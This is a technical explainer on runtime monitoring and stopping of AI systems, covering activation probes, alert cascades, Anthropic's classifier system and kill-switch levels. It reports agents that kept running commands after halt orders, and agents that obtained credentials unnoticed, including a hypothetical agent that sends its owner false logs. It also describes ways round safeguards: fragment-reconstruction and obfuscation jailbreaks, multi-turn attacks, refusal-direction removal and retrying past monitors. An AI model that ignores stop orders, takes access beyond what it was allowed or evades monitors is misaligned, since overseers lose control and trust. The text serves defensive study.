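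The probes in this study classified film reviews and spam, which is easier than detecting deception. Khatri expects safety probes to be more sensitive, because they work on harder cases and have to keep false alarms rare. Real servers also use larger batches.

The study had to exclude one combination because Gemma-3-4B's activations exceeded the largest number that float16 can represent. Most of the stored values became "not a number" (NaN), which marks an undefined result. Comparing NaN with a threshold always gives "false", so a monitor that acts only when the score is above the threshold would never fire. Monitoring software should treat NaN as a failed reading.

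### Privacy of stored activations and scores

A monitor needs activations only briefly, but an operator may want to keep them to train new probes or investigate alerts. Stored activations can be as sensitive as the conversation itself. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in standard transformers two different prompts almost never produce the same activation at the last token. It also gives an algorithm that recovers the exact prompt from one layer's activations. The first activation depends only on the first token, so the algorithm tries tokens until one reproduces that activation. It then keeps that token and repeats the search at the next position.

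The algorithm needs the model's weights and an activation for every token, so a log that keeps only the last token's activation is harder to reverse, although in principle that activation still identifies the prompt. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) used a different search method on GPT-2 and recovered 97.5% of ten-token prompts exactly.

Much longer texts are also at risk. In *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025) reconstructed a medical prompt of 4,112 tokens from a middle layer of Llama-3-8B, with a token-matching score of 86.9 out of 100. The attackers they consider include a safety auditor who is allowed to see activations and secretly keeps them. The auditor might not need the model's weights, because a second model trained to translate activations back into text scored 81.6 on prompts of about 1,000 tokens.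 The researchers tried four defences, including added noise and lower numerical precision, but none stopped this attack without badly damaging the monitored model's output. If Apollo Research's proposal to give outside evaluators access to activations covered real customers' conversations, that access would therefore need the same privacy rules as access to text.

A single score can reveal something about a person, even though it cannot be turned back into a conversation. For example, a record that someone's chats often score as high-stakes might point to a medical or legal problem. Undercurrent's logs record an activation's dimensions and number format, not its values, and the version that sends logs to another server removes prompt text by default. Khatri advises operators to tell users what they monitor and to delete records they no longer need. The project's documentation also discourages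 using probes to infer sensitive personal traits.

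## Setting the alarm threshold and checking alerts in stages

The rarer harm is, the larger the share of a monitor's alerts that are false. Suppose 100 of a service's 1,000,000 exchanges are harmful, a rate ten times lower than in the earlier example of a company's agents. A probe that catches 90% of the harmful exchanges and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones raises 90 true alerts and 9,999 false ones. Fewer than one alert in a hundred is correct, so the service can't sensibly block every flagged exchange or have a person read each one.

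The share of alerts that are correct, called the *precision*, is

precision = b·c / (b·c + (1 − b)·f)

where b is the base rate, c the share of harmful exchanges caught and f the false positive rate. When b is this small, almost everything depends on f. Catching all 100 harmful exchanges would raise the precision only from 0.9% to 1.0%, but cutting the false positive rate from 1% to 0.01% would raise it to 47%.

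A single monitor usually has to miss much more harm to reach such a low rate. The alternative is a cascade, in which a second monitor checks only the exchanges that the first one flags. Suppose the second monitor checks the 10,089 flagged exchanges and confirms 90% of the true alerts and 0.5% of the false ones. That leaves 81 true alerts and about 50 false ones, so about 62% of the remaining alerts are correct. The second monitor reads only 1% of the traffic, so it can use far more compute per exchange than the probe. The service still misses 19 harmful exchanges, ten at the first stage and nine at the second.

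### When both monitors make the same mistakes

This calculation assumes that the two monitors err independently, meaning that the second monitor is no more likely to flag a harmless exchange if the probe has flagged it. Suppose the second monitor would flag 0.5% of all harmless exchanges, or about 5,000 in the million. If its errors are unrelated to the probe's, about 50 of them fall among the probe's 9,999 false alerts. But if both monitors tend to flag the same harmless exchanges, such as questions about computer security, all 5,000 could fall there, and fewer than one in fifty of the exchanges flagged by both would be harmful.

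A cascade raises an alert only if both monitors flag an exchange, so it catches more attacks when the monitors' misses overlap. If the second monitor missed exactly the ten harmful exchanges that the probe missed, it would confirm all 90 true alerts instead of 81. Shared misses are harmful when an operator runs two monitors side by side and acts if either one flags an exchange. Two monitors that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss only 1% if their misses were independent, but 10% if they missed the same attacks.

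*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) measured how much the requests caught by monitors overlap with those the model refuses. It tested seven monitors, four that read text and three that read activations, on 647 harmful requests, each written in three versions that varied in bluntness. Google's Gemma-4-31B answered 12 of the blunt versions and 340 of the indirect ones. The monitors also did worst on indirect wording. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chats, an attention probe caught 71% of the indirect requests that the model refused, but only 22% of those it answered. Catching a request that the model would have refused anyway adds little protection, so a catch rate measured on bluntly worded attacks can make a monitor look more useful than it is.

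In 15 of the 21 possible pairs of monitors, both monitors missed the same requests more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Karne looked most closely at 344 requests that the model refused when they were worded bluntly but answered when they were worded more softly. The best single monitor missed 153 of them. The best pair, acting when either monitor fired, missed 108 but flagged 1.8% of ordinary chats. When the best single monitor was allowed to flag 1.8% too, it missed 116. When pairs were limited to flagging 1% of ordinary chats in total, no pair that acted on either alarm beat the best single monitor, and only one pair beat it by averaging the two scores.

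Karne argues that the model and the monitors all treat blunt wording as a sign of harm, so softer wording makes the model more likely to answer and the monitors less likely to fire. Training a monitor helped more than adding monitors. After Karne fine-tuned one text monitor on harmless and harmful requests in all three wordings, it caught 89% of the indirect requests the model answered, up from 24%.

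### Choosing the threshold

The simplest way to set a threshold is to score a large sample of harmless traffic, decide what share of false alarms the operator can tolerate, such as 1%, and pick the score that only that share exceeds. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) compared several monitoring methods with statistical guarantees and found that calibrating a single threshold was simple and effective. However, no threshold will work well if the scores don't help distinguish harmful traffic from harmless traffic.

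Operators also have to decide whether to count false alarms per exchange or per session. If a monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of exchanges, and its errors are independent, a session of 100 exchanges has a 9.5% chance of at least one false alarm. One alarm can interrupt an agent's whole job, so *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* calibrates its probe on whole sessions. The developers, at the AI company Reflection AI, first set separate thresholds for the user's requests and the model's own work, because harmless examples of the two get different scores. They then shifted both thresholds together until the probe flagged at most 5% of harmless validation sessions.

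Those validation sessions were chosen to be difficult. The probe flagged 5.44% of similar test sessions, but only 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions at the same thresholds. The false positive rate therefore depends on the kind of traffic as well as the threshold, so an operator has to measure it again on its own users.

Very low false positive rates are also hard to verify. One of the language models tested for comparison flagged none of the 3,217 coding sessions. That result is still consistent with a true false positive rate as high as 0.12%, or 1,200 false alarms in a million sessions. The cascade in the opening example has a false positive rate of 0.005%. To show with 95% confidence that a real system does as well, an operator would need about 60,000 harmless exchanges without a false alarm.

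A limit on false alarms does not settle how many missed attacks are acceptable in return. For their Gemini probes, Kramár and colleagues combined the two kinds of error into one number and chose the threshold that made it smallest on validation data:

weighted error = Σ_i w_i e_i / Σ_i w_i

Here e_i is the error rate on dataset i, and the weight w_i is

- 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic;
- 5 for missed attacks;
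- 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions that resemble attacks.

With weights of 50 and 5, the rate of ordinary false alarms therefore counts ten times as much as the rate of misses. But in the example of a million exchanges, one percentage point of false alarms is 9,999 exchanges, while one percentage point of misses is a single exchange. One missed attack therefore counts as much as about 1,000 false alarms.

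The result is sensitive to the weights. Kramár and colleagues first gave misses a weight of 1. With that weight, their selected probe flagged 0.2% of ordinary short prompts instead of 0.7%, but it missed 17% of short attacks instead of 9%, and 70% of rewritten attacks instead of 42%. They raised the weight because these miss rates were so high.

An operator can set hard limits instead. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), who developed Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, tried many pairs of thresholds for a prompt classifier and a reply classifier. They kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks while staying within three limits on false alarms. One limit was that the classifiers could raise the refusal rate on multi-turn WildChat conversations by at most half a percentage point. With limits like these, a good result on one kind of traffic cannot make up for an unacceptable one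 on another. Kramár and colleagues also tried hard limits but found them confusing, because a tiny change in a rate could change which probe looked best.

### Sending doubtful cases to a language model

A single threshold treats a score just above the line in the same way as a score near 1. Kramár and colleagues therefore use two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂, and let a language model decide the cases between them:

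- if the probe's score is at or below τ₁, treat the prompt as harmless;
- if it is between τ₁ and τ₂, use the language model's verdict;
- if it is at or above τ₂, treat the prompt as harmful.

For example, with thresholds of 0.2 and 0.9, a prompt scoring 0.05 would pass, one scoring 0.6 would go to the language model, and one scoring 0.95 would trigger the safeguard immediately.

To find good thresholds, Kramár and colleagues start by sending every prompt to the language model. They then let the probe decide more cases alone, working inward from the highest and lowest scores and each time choosing the end that adds less error per call saved. Sometimes the error falls, because the probe is right where the language model was wrong. The procedure gives the lowest error available for each number of calls. An operator limited to a fixed number of calls might do slightly better by switching at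 random between two pairs of thresholds, but Kramár and colleagues point out that attackers could then resubmit a prompt until chance let it through.

With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the second stage, the best cascade sent about 8% of cases to Flash and had a lower error than either monitor alone. Sending more cases made the error rise again. A cascade could beat Flash alone at about one fiftieth of its cost. The saving is better established than the gain in accuracy, because the error bars were wide and overlapping, and the researchers compared thresholds directly on the test data. The 8% figure also conflicts with an appendix, which lists about 3% for the same cascade.

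McKenzie and colleagues used another rule in their cascade for high-stakes conversations. They ranked all conversations by the probe's score, sent a fixed share from the middle of the ranking to a language model, and averaged the two scores. They used the middle of the ranking instead of scores near 0.5 because the probe's scores were poor estimates of probability.

The cascade worked well with small and medium-sized language models. Running a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on only the 40% of cases where the probe was least certain was as accurate as running it on every case. A model with 1 billion parameters did worse than the probe, but combining the two gave better results than the probe alone. The cascade came close to matching the strongest monitor, a prompted Llama-3.3-70B, with a fraction of the compute.

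However, half the conversations in these tests were high-stakes, so the two groups met in the middle of the ranking. If only one exchange in 10,000 is harmful, the middle of the ranking is plainly harmless, and the harmful exchanges should be near the top. An operator who copied the rule unchanged would send the language model the wrong cases. McKenzie and colleagues suggest using the probe as a first filter with a false positive rate of 20 to 40%, because it catches far more at that rate than at 1%. A second stage would then have to check 200,000 to 400,000 of every million exchanges.

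A larger model is not always a better second monitor. In Reflection AI's tests on long agent sessions, the probe detected 93.1% of harmful passages, while the much larger language model Kimi K3 detected 72.7%. The probe was trained to detect cyber misuse, whereas Kimi K3 was only given a written policy. As the second stage of a cascade, Kimi K3 could have rejected many of the probe's correct alerts. On short, isolated requests, however, the language models separated harmful from harmless requests better than the probe did when few false alarms were allowed.

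### Anthropic's production cascade

Anthropic has the best-documented cascade in a commercial product. It guards against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and grew out of a system that Sharma and colleagues built in 2025. They wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and had a language model generate training examples from it. They used these examples to train two classifiers, one to read prompts and one to score replies token by token.

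An estimated 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying to break a prototype, for rewards of up to $15,000. They were looking for a *universal jailbreak*, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all of a set of dangerous questions. None of their 113 reports showed answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail an unprotected model gave. But the prototype refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, too much for a usable product.

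A later version, limited to chemical weapons, blocked more than 95% of automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, it raised refusals by about 19, or 0.38 percentage points. It also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The human attackers had not tested this version. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that participants in a bug bounty found one universal jailbreak in the first-generation system.

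Cunningham and colleagues describe two kinds of attack that got past separate classifiers for prompts and replies. In a *reconstruction attack*, the attacker splits a harmful question into fragments, for example by hiding them in the functions of a computer program, and asks the model to put them together. In an *obfuscation attack*, the model disguises its answer, perhaps by calling chemicals "food flavorings", so the reply looks harmless to a classifier that checks it without the prompt. The researchers therefore replaced the prompt classifier with an *exchange classifier*, which checks the reply together with the prompt. This made attacks harder but took 50% more computation.

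They then cut the cost in two steps. First, they had a smaller classifier screen all traffic and send about 10% of it to a larger one. In the final design, which protects Claude Sonnet 4.5, a linear probe does the screening. It scores every exchange as the model writes, and when the score passes a threshold, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange too. The system combines their raw scores:

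z_final = 0.55 z_probe + 0.45 z_classifier

Anthropic has not published the final threshold, but suppose it were 0. An exchange with a probe score of +1 and a classifier score of −2 would total −0.35 and pass. If the probe score were +3 instead, the total would be 0.75 and the system would refuse. A low classifier score can therefore offset a mildly high probe score, but not always a very high one. Unlike in Google's two-threshold rule, a high probe score never blocks an exchange unless the classifier has also scored it.

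Anthropic ran the system in *shadow mode* from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, scoring real traffic without acting on the results. Out of every million exchanges, the probe escalated about 55,000 (5.5%) and the full system flagged 500 (0.05%), so the second stage cleared about 99% of what the probe sent it. Anthropic does not say how many of the flagged exchanges were harmful. If 100 in a million exchanges were harmful, as in the opening example, at least 400 of the 500 flags would be false.

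People then spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the system. Cunningham and colleagues count a *high-risk vulnerability* when an attack gets answers to more than five of eight target questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's answer. The table compares the four designs they tested.

| System | Monitoring cost (separate classifiers = 100) | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Production traffic refused |
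|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Production system, with probe | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

In 30 hours of work, the attackers found only one high-risk vulnerability in the production system and no jailbreak that answered all eight questions at half the unprotected model's detail. This was the best result of the four systems, but one vulnerability is too few to rank them reliably. At the two-classifier cascade's rate, the attackers would have found an average of 1.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries, so finding one is not good evidence of improvement. At the rate for separate classifiers, they would have found an average of 3.7, and would have found one or none by chance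 about 12% of the time. The target questions, rewards and protected models also changed between tests.

The bounty results also provide little evidence about what the most capable attackers can do. Experts outside the program found universal jailbreaks for the two-classifier cascade, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

Anthropic compares the 0.05% refusal rate with the 2025 system's 0.38%, which makes the improvement look larger than it probably was. Its later implementation of the older design refused only 0.073% of production traffic, and the two intermediate systems refused less than the final one. The reduction in compute is much clearer, as the production system uses about one fortieth as much as the single exchange classifier and one eighth as much as the two-classifier cascade.

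The savings depend on the tendency, noted earlier, of probes and text classifiers to make different mistakes. In the test on recorded jailbreaks, combining the probe with the Haiku classifier stopped more attacks than combining two external classifiers, which took more compute to run. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights on the same data they used to measure the result, but equal weights did almost as well. They trained the probe and the classifiers on similar data, so the difference probably arises because the probe reads the model's activations and the classifiers read text. An external classifier has to infer from the text that a "food flavoring" stands for a chemical. The protected model has to represent that meaning to write a useful answer, so the probe may be able to detect it in the activations.

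That advantage has limits, because in Karne's tests the model's internal signal of harm weakened as the wording softened, and the probes missed the same requests as the text monitors. A probe is more likely to help when an attacker hides a harmful meaning that the model still detects than when the model doesn't detect the harm either.

### What the first stage lets through

The second stage cannot catch an attack that the first stage missed. In the opening example, the probe misses ten harmful exchanges, and even a perfect second monitor would not recover them. An operator can lower the first threshold to catch more. Suppose the probe then catches 98 of the 100 harmful exchanges but flags 5.5% of the harmless ones. With the same second stage, the cascade would raise 88 true alerts instead of 81, but also 275 false ones instead of 50, and the second monitor would have to read five times as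 many exchanges. Under Google's two-threshold rule, some false alarms also go uncorrected, because the language model does not check exchanges that score above τ₂.

Attackers can also try many times. Reflection AI replayed recorded attacks that had succeeded against its model to see which its probe would have stopped. The share of all attempts that succeeded without an alert fell from 8.27% to 0.56%, but the probe still missed at least one successful attack for 16 of the 88 harmful goals. Feedback from the probe might have helped the attacking program adapt, but it received none.

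Operators can learn what the first stage misses only by checking some of the exchanges it passes, as OpenAI does with random samples. A random sample can reveal a large failure but will usually miss rare ones. In the example, the probe passes 989,911 exchanges, ten of them harmful, so a sample of 10,000 has about a one in ten chance of containing any of the ten. If a new jailbreak spread and 1,000 harmful exchanges got through, a sample of the same size would contain about ten.

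Sampling mostly from scores just below the threshold would find more of the attacks that narrowly avoided an alert. But a well-disguised attack can score very low, so the operator also needs some samples from the bottom of the range. The person or model that checks the samples must be able to recognise attacks that the probe missed.

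## What can be stopped, from one reply to a whole deployment

Once a cascade has confirmed an alert, the operator must decide what to stop. The choices run from changing a few numbers inside the model to cutting the power to a building. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a guide from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes each choice by its level, owner and action. The level is the part of the technology where the stop takes effect, such as hardware, networks or software. The owner is whoever has technical control of the switch, which may not be the company that built the AI. The action can be narrow or broad at any level. At the network level, for example, an operator can block one address or cut the connections between many.

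The table orders seven interventions from narrow to broad. The speeds assume that the owner has already decided to act.

| Intervention | Who holds the switch | How fast it acts | What else it disrupts | Can the owner lift it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppress an internal feature | Whoever runs the model | Within the current forward pass | Other abilities that use the same feature | Yes, for later tokens |
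| End a reply | Whoever runs the model | Within a few tokens | One user's answer | Yes, the user can ask again |
| Block a tool call | Whoever runs the agent's tools | Before the command runs | Later steps that depend on it | Yes, by approving the call |
| Pause an agent | Whoever runs the agent | Usually at its next checkpoint | The whole job | Yes, if the saved job is still valid |
| Revoke credentials | The owner of the account or system | The next time the system checks them | Other programs that share them | Yes, by issuing new ones |
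| Withdraw a model | The developer or hosting company | Hours, in a case from June 2026 | Every customer who uses it | Yes, though that case took almost three weeks |
| Disconnect chips or a data centre | The data-centre operator, or the electricity company | Seconds for one cable, much longer for a site with backup power | All other work on the same hardware | Yes, but interrupted work may be lost |

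Lifting a stop doesn't undo what the AI did before it was stopped. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assigns the job of undoing an agent's effects to whoever controls the environment it runs in, which may be the company using the agent, the platform provider or both.

### Switching off part of a model

The narrowest stop leaves the model running and removes one pattern from its activations. Suppose researchers have found a direction that accompanies some behaviour, perhaps with the difference-in-means method, and have scaled it to a vector r of length 1. The dot product h · r measures how much of that direction an activation h contains. Subtracting that amount *projects out* the direction:

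h′ = h − (h · r) r

If h = (2, 1) and r = (0.6, 0.8), then h · r = 2 and h′ = (2, 1) − (1.2, 1.6) = (0.8, −0.6). The new activation contains nothing along r, and the part at right angles to r is unchanged. *Clamping* sets the amount to a chosen value c instead of zero:

h′ = h + (c − h · r) r

A high c can force a behaviour such as refusal, and setting c to 0 gives the first formula. Each edit takes only about twice as much arithmetic as a linear probe, so it can take effect before the model generates its next token.

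Editing a single layer may not be enough, because later layers add to the residual stream and can restore the direction. Researchers therefore often repeat the edit at every layer. The edit can also disable the monitor. If a linear probe reads the direction r, projecting r out gives every input the same score, even if the danger remains. The probe has to read the activations before the edit, and the operator needs other evidence to tell whether the edit worked.

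*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) is a well-known demonstration that projection can turn off a safeguard. In 13 open-weight chat models, projecting out one direction made the models answer harmful requests they would otherwise have refused, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Removing the direction barely changed most scores on tests of knowledge and mathematics, but it lowered scores on a test of truthfulness. An edit can therefore be quite selective, but anyone who has a model's weights can use the same formula to remove its refusals.

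Operators can also clamp the features of a sparse autoencoder. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) describes an experiment with a dictionary of 16,384 features. For a chosen set of features linked to hazards, the researchers replaced each feature's value with

f_i = m × (its average value when the model correctly recognised a hazard)

and set m to 1 or 2. The paper concludes that methods of this kind could not correct the model's errors, even though its internal representations were nearly perfect.

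Clamping has worked better for refusal. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien and colleagues (2024) amplified a refusal feature in Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model. The model resisted jailbreaks better but did worse on ordinary benchmarks, including on harmless inputs unrelated to refusal.

One way to limit the damage is to intervene only when a probe fires:

h′ = h + g(h) α r

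Here g(h) is 1 if the probe's score is above its threshold and 0 otherwise, and α sets the strength. Adding a vector like this is called *activation steering*. *ALTSTEER* (2026) lists several methods that steer selectively. CAST and SafeSwitch apply refusal steering only for certain activations, and AdaSteer also adjusts the strength. AlphaSteer learns a correction that depends on the activation and constrains it to have little effect on harmless requests. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) uses clamping selectively, with the aim of removing knowledge from a model.

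A system can also keep the edit small. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) first uses a classifier to decide whether a prompt concerns shutdown. If it does, the system tries up to five steering strengths and picks the smallest one that changes the response enough without disturbing the model's output probabilities too much. The model has only 0.8 billion parameters, so the method may not work on larger models.

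Steering can go wrong even when the probe is right. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026), which combines probes with steering, cites a 2025 warning by Korznikov and colleagues that steering itself can make a model less safe. A model might also notice the edit. *Steering Awareness* (2025) reports that researchers could train models to detect steering and identify the injected concept, but this did not help the models resist it.

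### Representation rerouting

*Representation rerouting* builds the suppression into the weights, so it needs no monitor while the model runs. Zou, Phan and colleagues introduced it in 2024 in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*. They trained a model on harmful and harmless text while keeping a copy of the original for comparison. In simplified form, the loss was

L = c₁ max(0, cos(h_old, h_new)) on harmful text + c₂ ‖h_old − h_new‖ on harmless text

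The cosine is 1 when the old and new activations point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The first term therefore pushes the activations for harmful text away from their old direction, and the second keeps the activations for harmless text where they were. If an attack gets the trained model to start a harmful answer, the model tends to produce nonsense instead of finishing it.

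In the first tests on Llama-3-8B, representation rerouting cut the average success rate of a range of attacks from 38% to 4%, and the score on a test of ordinary conversation barely changed, from 8.05 to 8.00 out of 10. But other researchers soon found attacks that worked. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn and Geisler, 2024) reported a 100% success rate from directly optimising the numbers that represent the input tokens. This requires access to the weights, so a customer of a closed model could not do it. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) tested attacks that need no such access. People who spread their attacks over several turns succeeded more than 70% of the time against defences, including representation rerouting, where automated attacks had reportedly succeeded less than 10% of the time. Rerouting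 may make attacks harder, but a stop outside the model is still needed.

Changing the coding agent's activations would be a poor first response. The agent might write a garbled command or find another way to delete the tables, and the engineer might never learn what it had been about to do.

Ending the reply is blunter but easier to understand. The provider can also pass the request to another model, so the user still gets an answer. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that when the classifiers block a request to Claude Fable 5, the user receives a notice and the weaker Opus 4.8 handles the request. This fallback matters because Anthropic deliberately sets the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless.

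### Holding an action before it takes effect

A reply can end at any token, but a command needs a firm boundary between what the agent proposes and what the outside system does. Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, describe the usual procedure as a cycle of intercepting, evaluating and committing. Let s be the current state of the environment and t the tool call the agent proposes. The monitor holds the call and predicts the state that would follow:

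s′ = Δ(s, t)

The monitor then applies a policy Π to the predicted state s′. If Π(s′) is "allow", the tool runs and s′ becomes the new state. If Π(s′) is "block", the monitor discards s′, leaves the environment unchanged and sends the agent the reason, so the agent can try something else.

In the database example, t is the delete command and s′ is a database without the live orders. A policy that protects the orders table would block the command even if the agent mistook the table for a test table, an error that an activation probe might miss. A policy could also hold any delete command with a high probe score and send it to the engineer. In either case, the monitor has to predict the command's effects correctly, which is harder for a long script than for a command that deletes one table.

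Policies often depend on uncertain judgements, such as whether a message contains confidential data. Solko-Breslin and colleagues give the example of an agent about to send two messages to an outside service. A classifier estimates the risk that each contains confidential data at 0.45 and 0.25. A monitor that compares each risk with a threshold of 0.5 lets both messages through. But the chance that at least one is confidential is about 0.59 if the risks are independent (1 − 0.55 × 0.75), and could be as high as 0.70 if they are not (0.45 + 0.25). Their monitor calculates an upper limit on the combined risk that holds however the errors are related. This lets it catch small risks that add up to a large one, but an upper limit that is too cautious will also block useful work.

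*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that can defer a command to a robot as well as authorise or reject it. The gate rejects an order to throw a knife at somebody, because no precaution would make that safe. If important information is missing, it defers the command and prompts the user. If it authorises the task, it attaches conditions that must hold throughout, others that must hold before particular actions, and others that halt the robot immediately. The last group covers dangers that appear only after the robot has started moving.

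A system can block an action without ending the run. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) compares a gate that refuses a booking and lets the agent carry on with a monitor that can only halt the agent. The gate can enforce more kinds of rule than the monitor, but it cannot make the agent do the right thing, so the remaining failures are things the agent should have done but didn't. If the gate blocks the deletion of the live tables, for example, the test tables that should have been deleted are still in the database.

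### Holds that let actions through

Popular software for building agents already offers approval steps, cancellation and timeouts, but these don't always stop everything an operator would expect. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six open-source frameworks with small programs that logged when each action took effect. Five of them, including LangGraph, LlamaIndex Workflows and OpenAI's Agents SDK, could ask for approval before an action. In all five, the pause held only the branch waiting for approval, and other actions from the same step went ahead.

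Suppose the coding agent asks to delete the production tables and, in the same step, deletes their backups. The framework holds the first command for the engineer's approval, but the backups are deleted before the engineer can answer. Khan tested when this happens by running 1,000 randomly generated workflows on LangGraph. All 577 actions scheduled in the same step as the approval request took effect during the pause. None of the 331 concurrent actions scheduled for later steps did, nor did any of the 363 actions that came after the approval on the same path.

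Khan also found that some actions finished after the software had reported them cancelled or timed out. In the Python and JavaScript versions of LangGraph, resuming after an approval could repeat an action taken before the pause, such as a payment. Some frameworks avoided individual failures, so developers can fix these problems.

How often this flaw matters depends on whether the model requests several actions at once. In ten tasks written to test for this, GPT-4o combined a call that needed approval with another call in 14% of runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 4%. When Khan connected live models to unmodified frameworks, an action leaked in 215 of 1,200 runs, including every run where the model had combined calls this way. In more natural customer-service tasks, models issued changes one at a time and the flaw did not appear, although a malicious instruction hidden in the input could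 trigger it.

The repair is a separate program that every action must pass through before it reaches the outside world. It holds all of a run's actions during a pause, records rejections, and blocks duplicates and late actions from a cancelled run. It stopped every violation Khan had measured, added about a millisecond to each change and blocked no legitimate changes in the customer-service tasks. It protects only the routes that go through it, so if a tool can write directly to a shared disk, the operator has to close that route separately.

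### Pausing an agent and keeping it stopped

If an agent has tried to delete live data once, the engineer may want to stop the whole job while finding out why. Asking the agent to stop is unreliable. In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, Munirathinam (2026) gave agents a routine server check and, partway through, sent them an order to halt. Agents running on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini kept working in all 40 trials, running about 2.5 more commands on average. They all acknowledged the order when it came as a message in the conversation, but none mentioned it when it appeared in the output of a command. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 80% of trials with the same set-up.

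These are older models, and newer ones may comply more often. But the surrounding software can stop an agent without its cooperation. Munirathinam added a component that ended the agent's loop as soon as the halt order appeared. It stopped the agent in all 120 trials across six models, while requests alone worked 23% of the time on the same task. The Singapore Consensus recommends building the controls outside the agent's reasoning, with steps that range from slowing or pausing the agent to isolating it and then shutting it down.

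A forced stop in the middle of an action can leave data half changed. *enclawed* (2026), a framework for securing AI assistants, therefore has the agent's code check between actions for a pause or stop. The code waits if the operator has paused the session and exits if the operator has stopped it. A long action will still finish before the stop takes effect, so dangerous actions need a separate hold before they start.

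In enclawed, a paused session can resume, but a stop is final and the operator has to start a new session. Other designs keep a halt in place until a person clears it. Emergency stop buttons on industrial machines have long worked this way. The button stays down until someone releases it by hand, and releasing it allows the machine to be restarted but doesn't restart it.

An agent that restarts automatically gets repeated chances to get past the monitor. Suppose the monitor catches a harmful command 90% of the time and its errors are independent. If the agent tries again after each stop, the chance that at least one of ten attempts gets through is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

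A second reason is that a system with authority over its own limits could end a halt by changing them. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) addresses this for agents whose behaviour drifts away from an approved baseline A₀. The system estimates the drift D(t) and halts when it reaches a threshold θ. If the drift falls below θ again within a set period, the system can recover on its own. If the drift stays at or above θ for the whole period, the halt becomes persistent and goes to people outside the system. The design also requires that

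A₀(t) = A₀(0) for all t

so the running system can never alter its own baseline. Otherwise it could clear the halt by redefining the drifted behaviour as normal. For the same reason, an anomaly detector should not refit itself automatically during a halt.

### Revoking credentials and withdrawing a model

Pausing an agent may not stop programs it has started elsewhere. If the coding agent started a script on another server, the script could keep deleting tables after the agent is paused. The company could revoke the cloud credentials that the agent and script share, and the database would then reject further commands from either. This would also break anything else that relies on those credentials, such as a nightly backup, so it helps to give each agent its own credentials.

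People can revoke only the credentials they know about. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) note that agents in tests have obtained accounts and access tokens without their operators' knowledge. They describe a hypothetical agent that breaks into a few hundred organisations and creates new credentials while sending its owner false logs. Without a complete list of the agent's access, nobody could be sure they had revoked all of it.

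If the engineer instead finds that the fault is in the model itself, and that agents at other companies are deleting live tables too, stopping one agent would not be enough. The model's developer could withdraw the model from everyone, which none of the affected companies could do unless they hosted it.

On 12 June 2026, the American government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers. Its other models stayed available. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that users lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m. that day.

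The government was concerned about a reported way around Fable's cybersecurity safeguards, and Anthropic disputed that it justified a recall. The order targeted one group of users, but Anthropic's controls could not separate that group from the rest, so the stop affected everyone. Access returned on 1 July, after Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also flags more harmless coding requests than before.

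A developer can only withdraw copies it controls. OpenAI controlled the internal prototype involved in the Hugging Face break-in and has "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" it from research access (Fortune, 2026). Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

### Cutting off chips and data centres

Hardware controls work even if the software no longer responds to its operator. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists possible controls at data centres, including kill switches in chips and limits on the connections between chips. Limiting the connections could slow large models that need many chips working together but leave the chips usable for small jobs.

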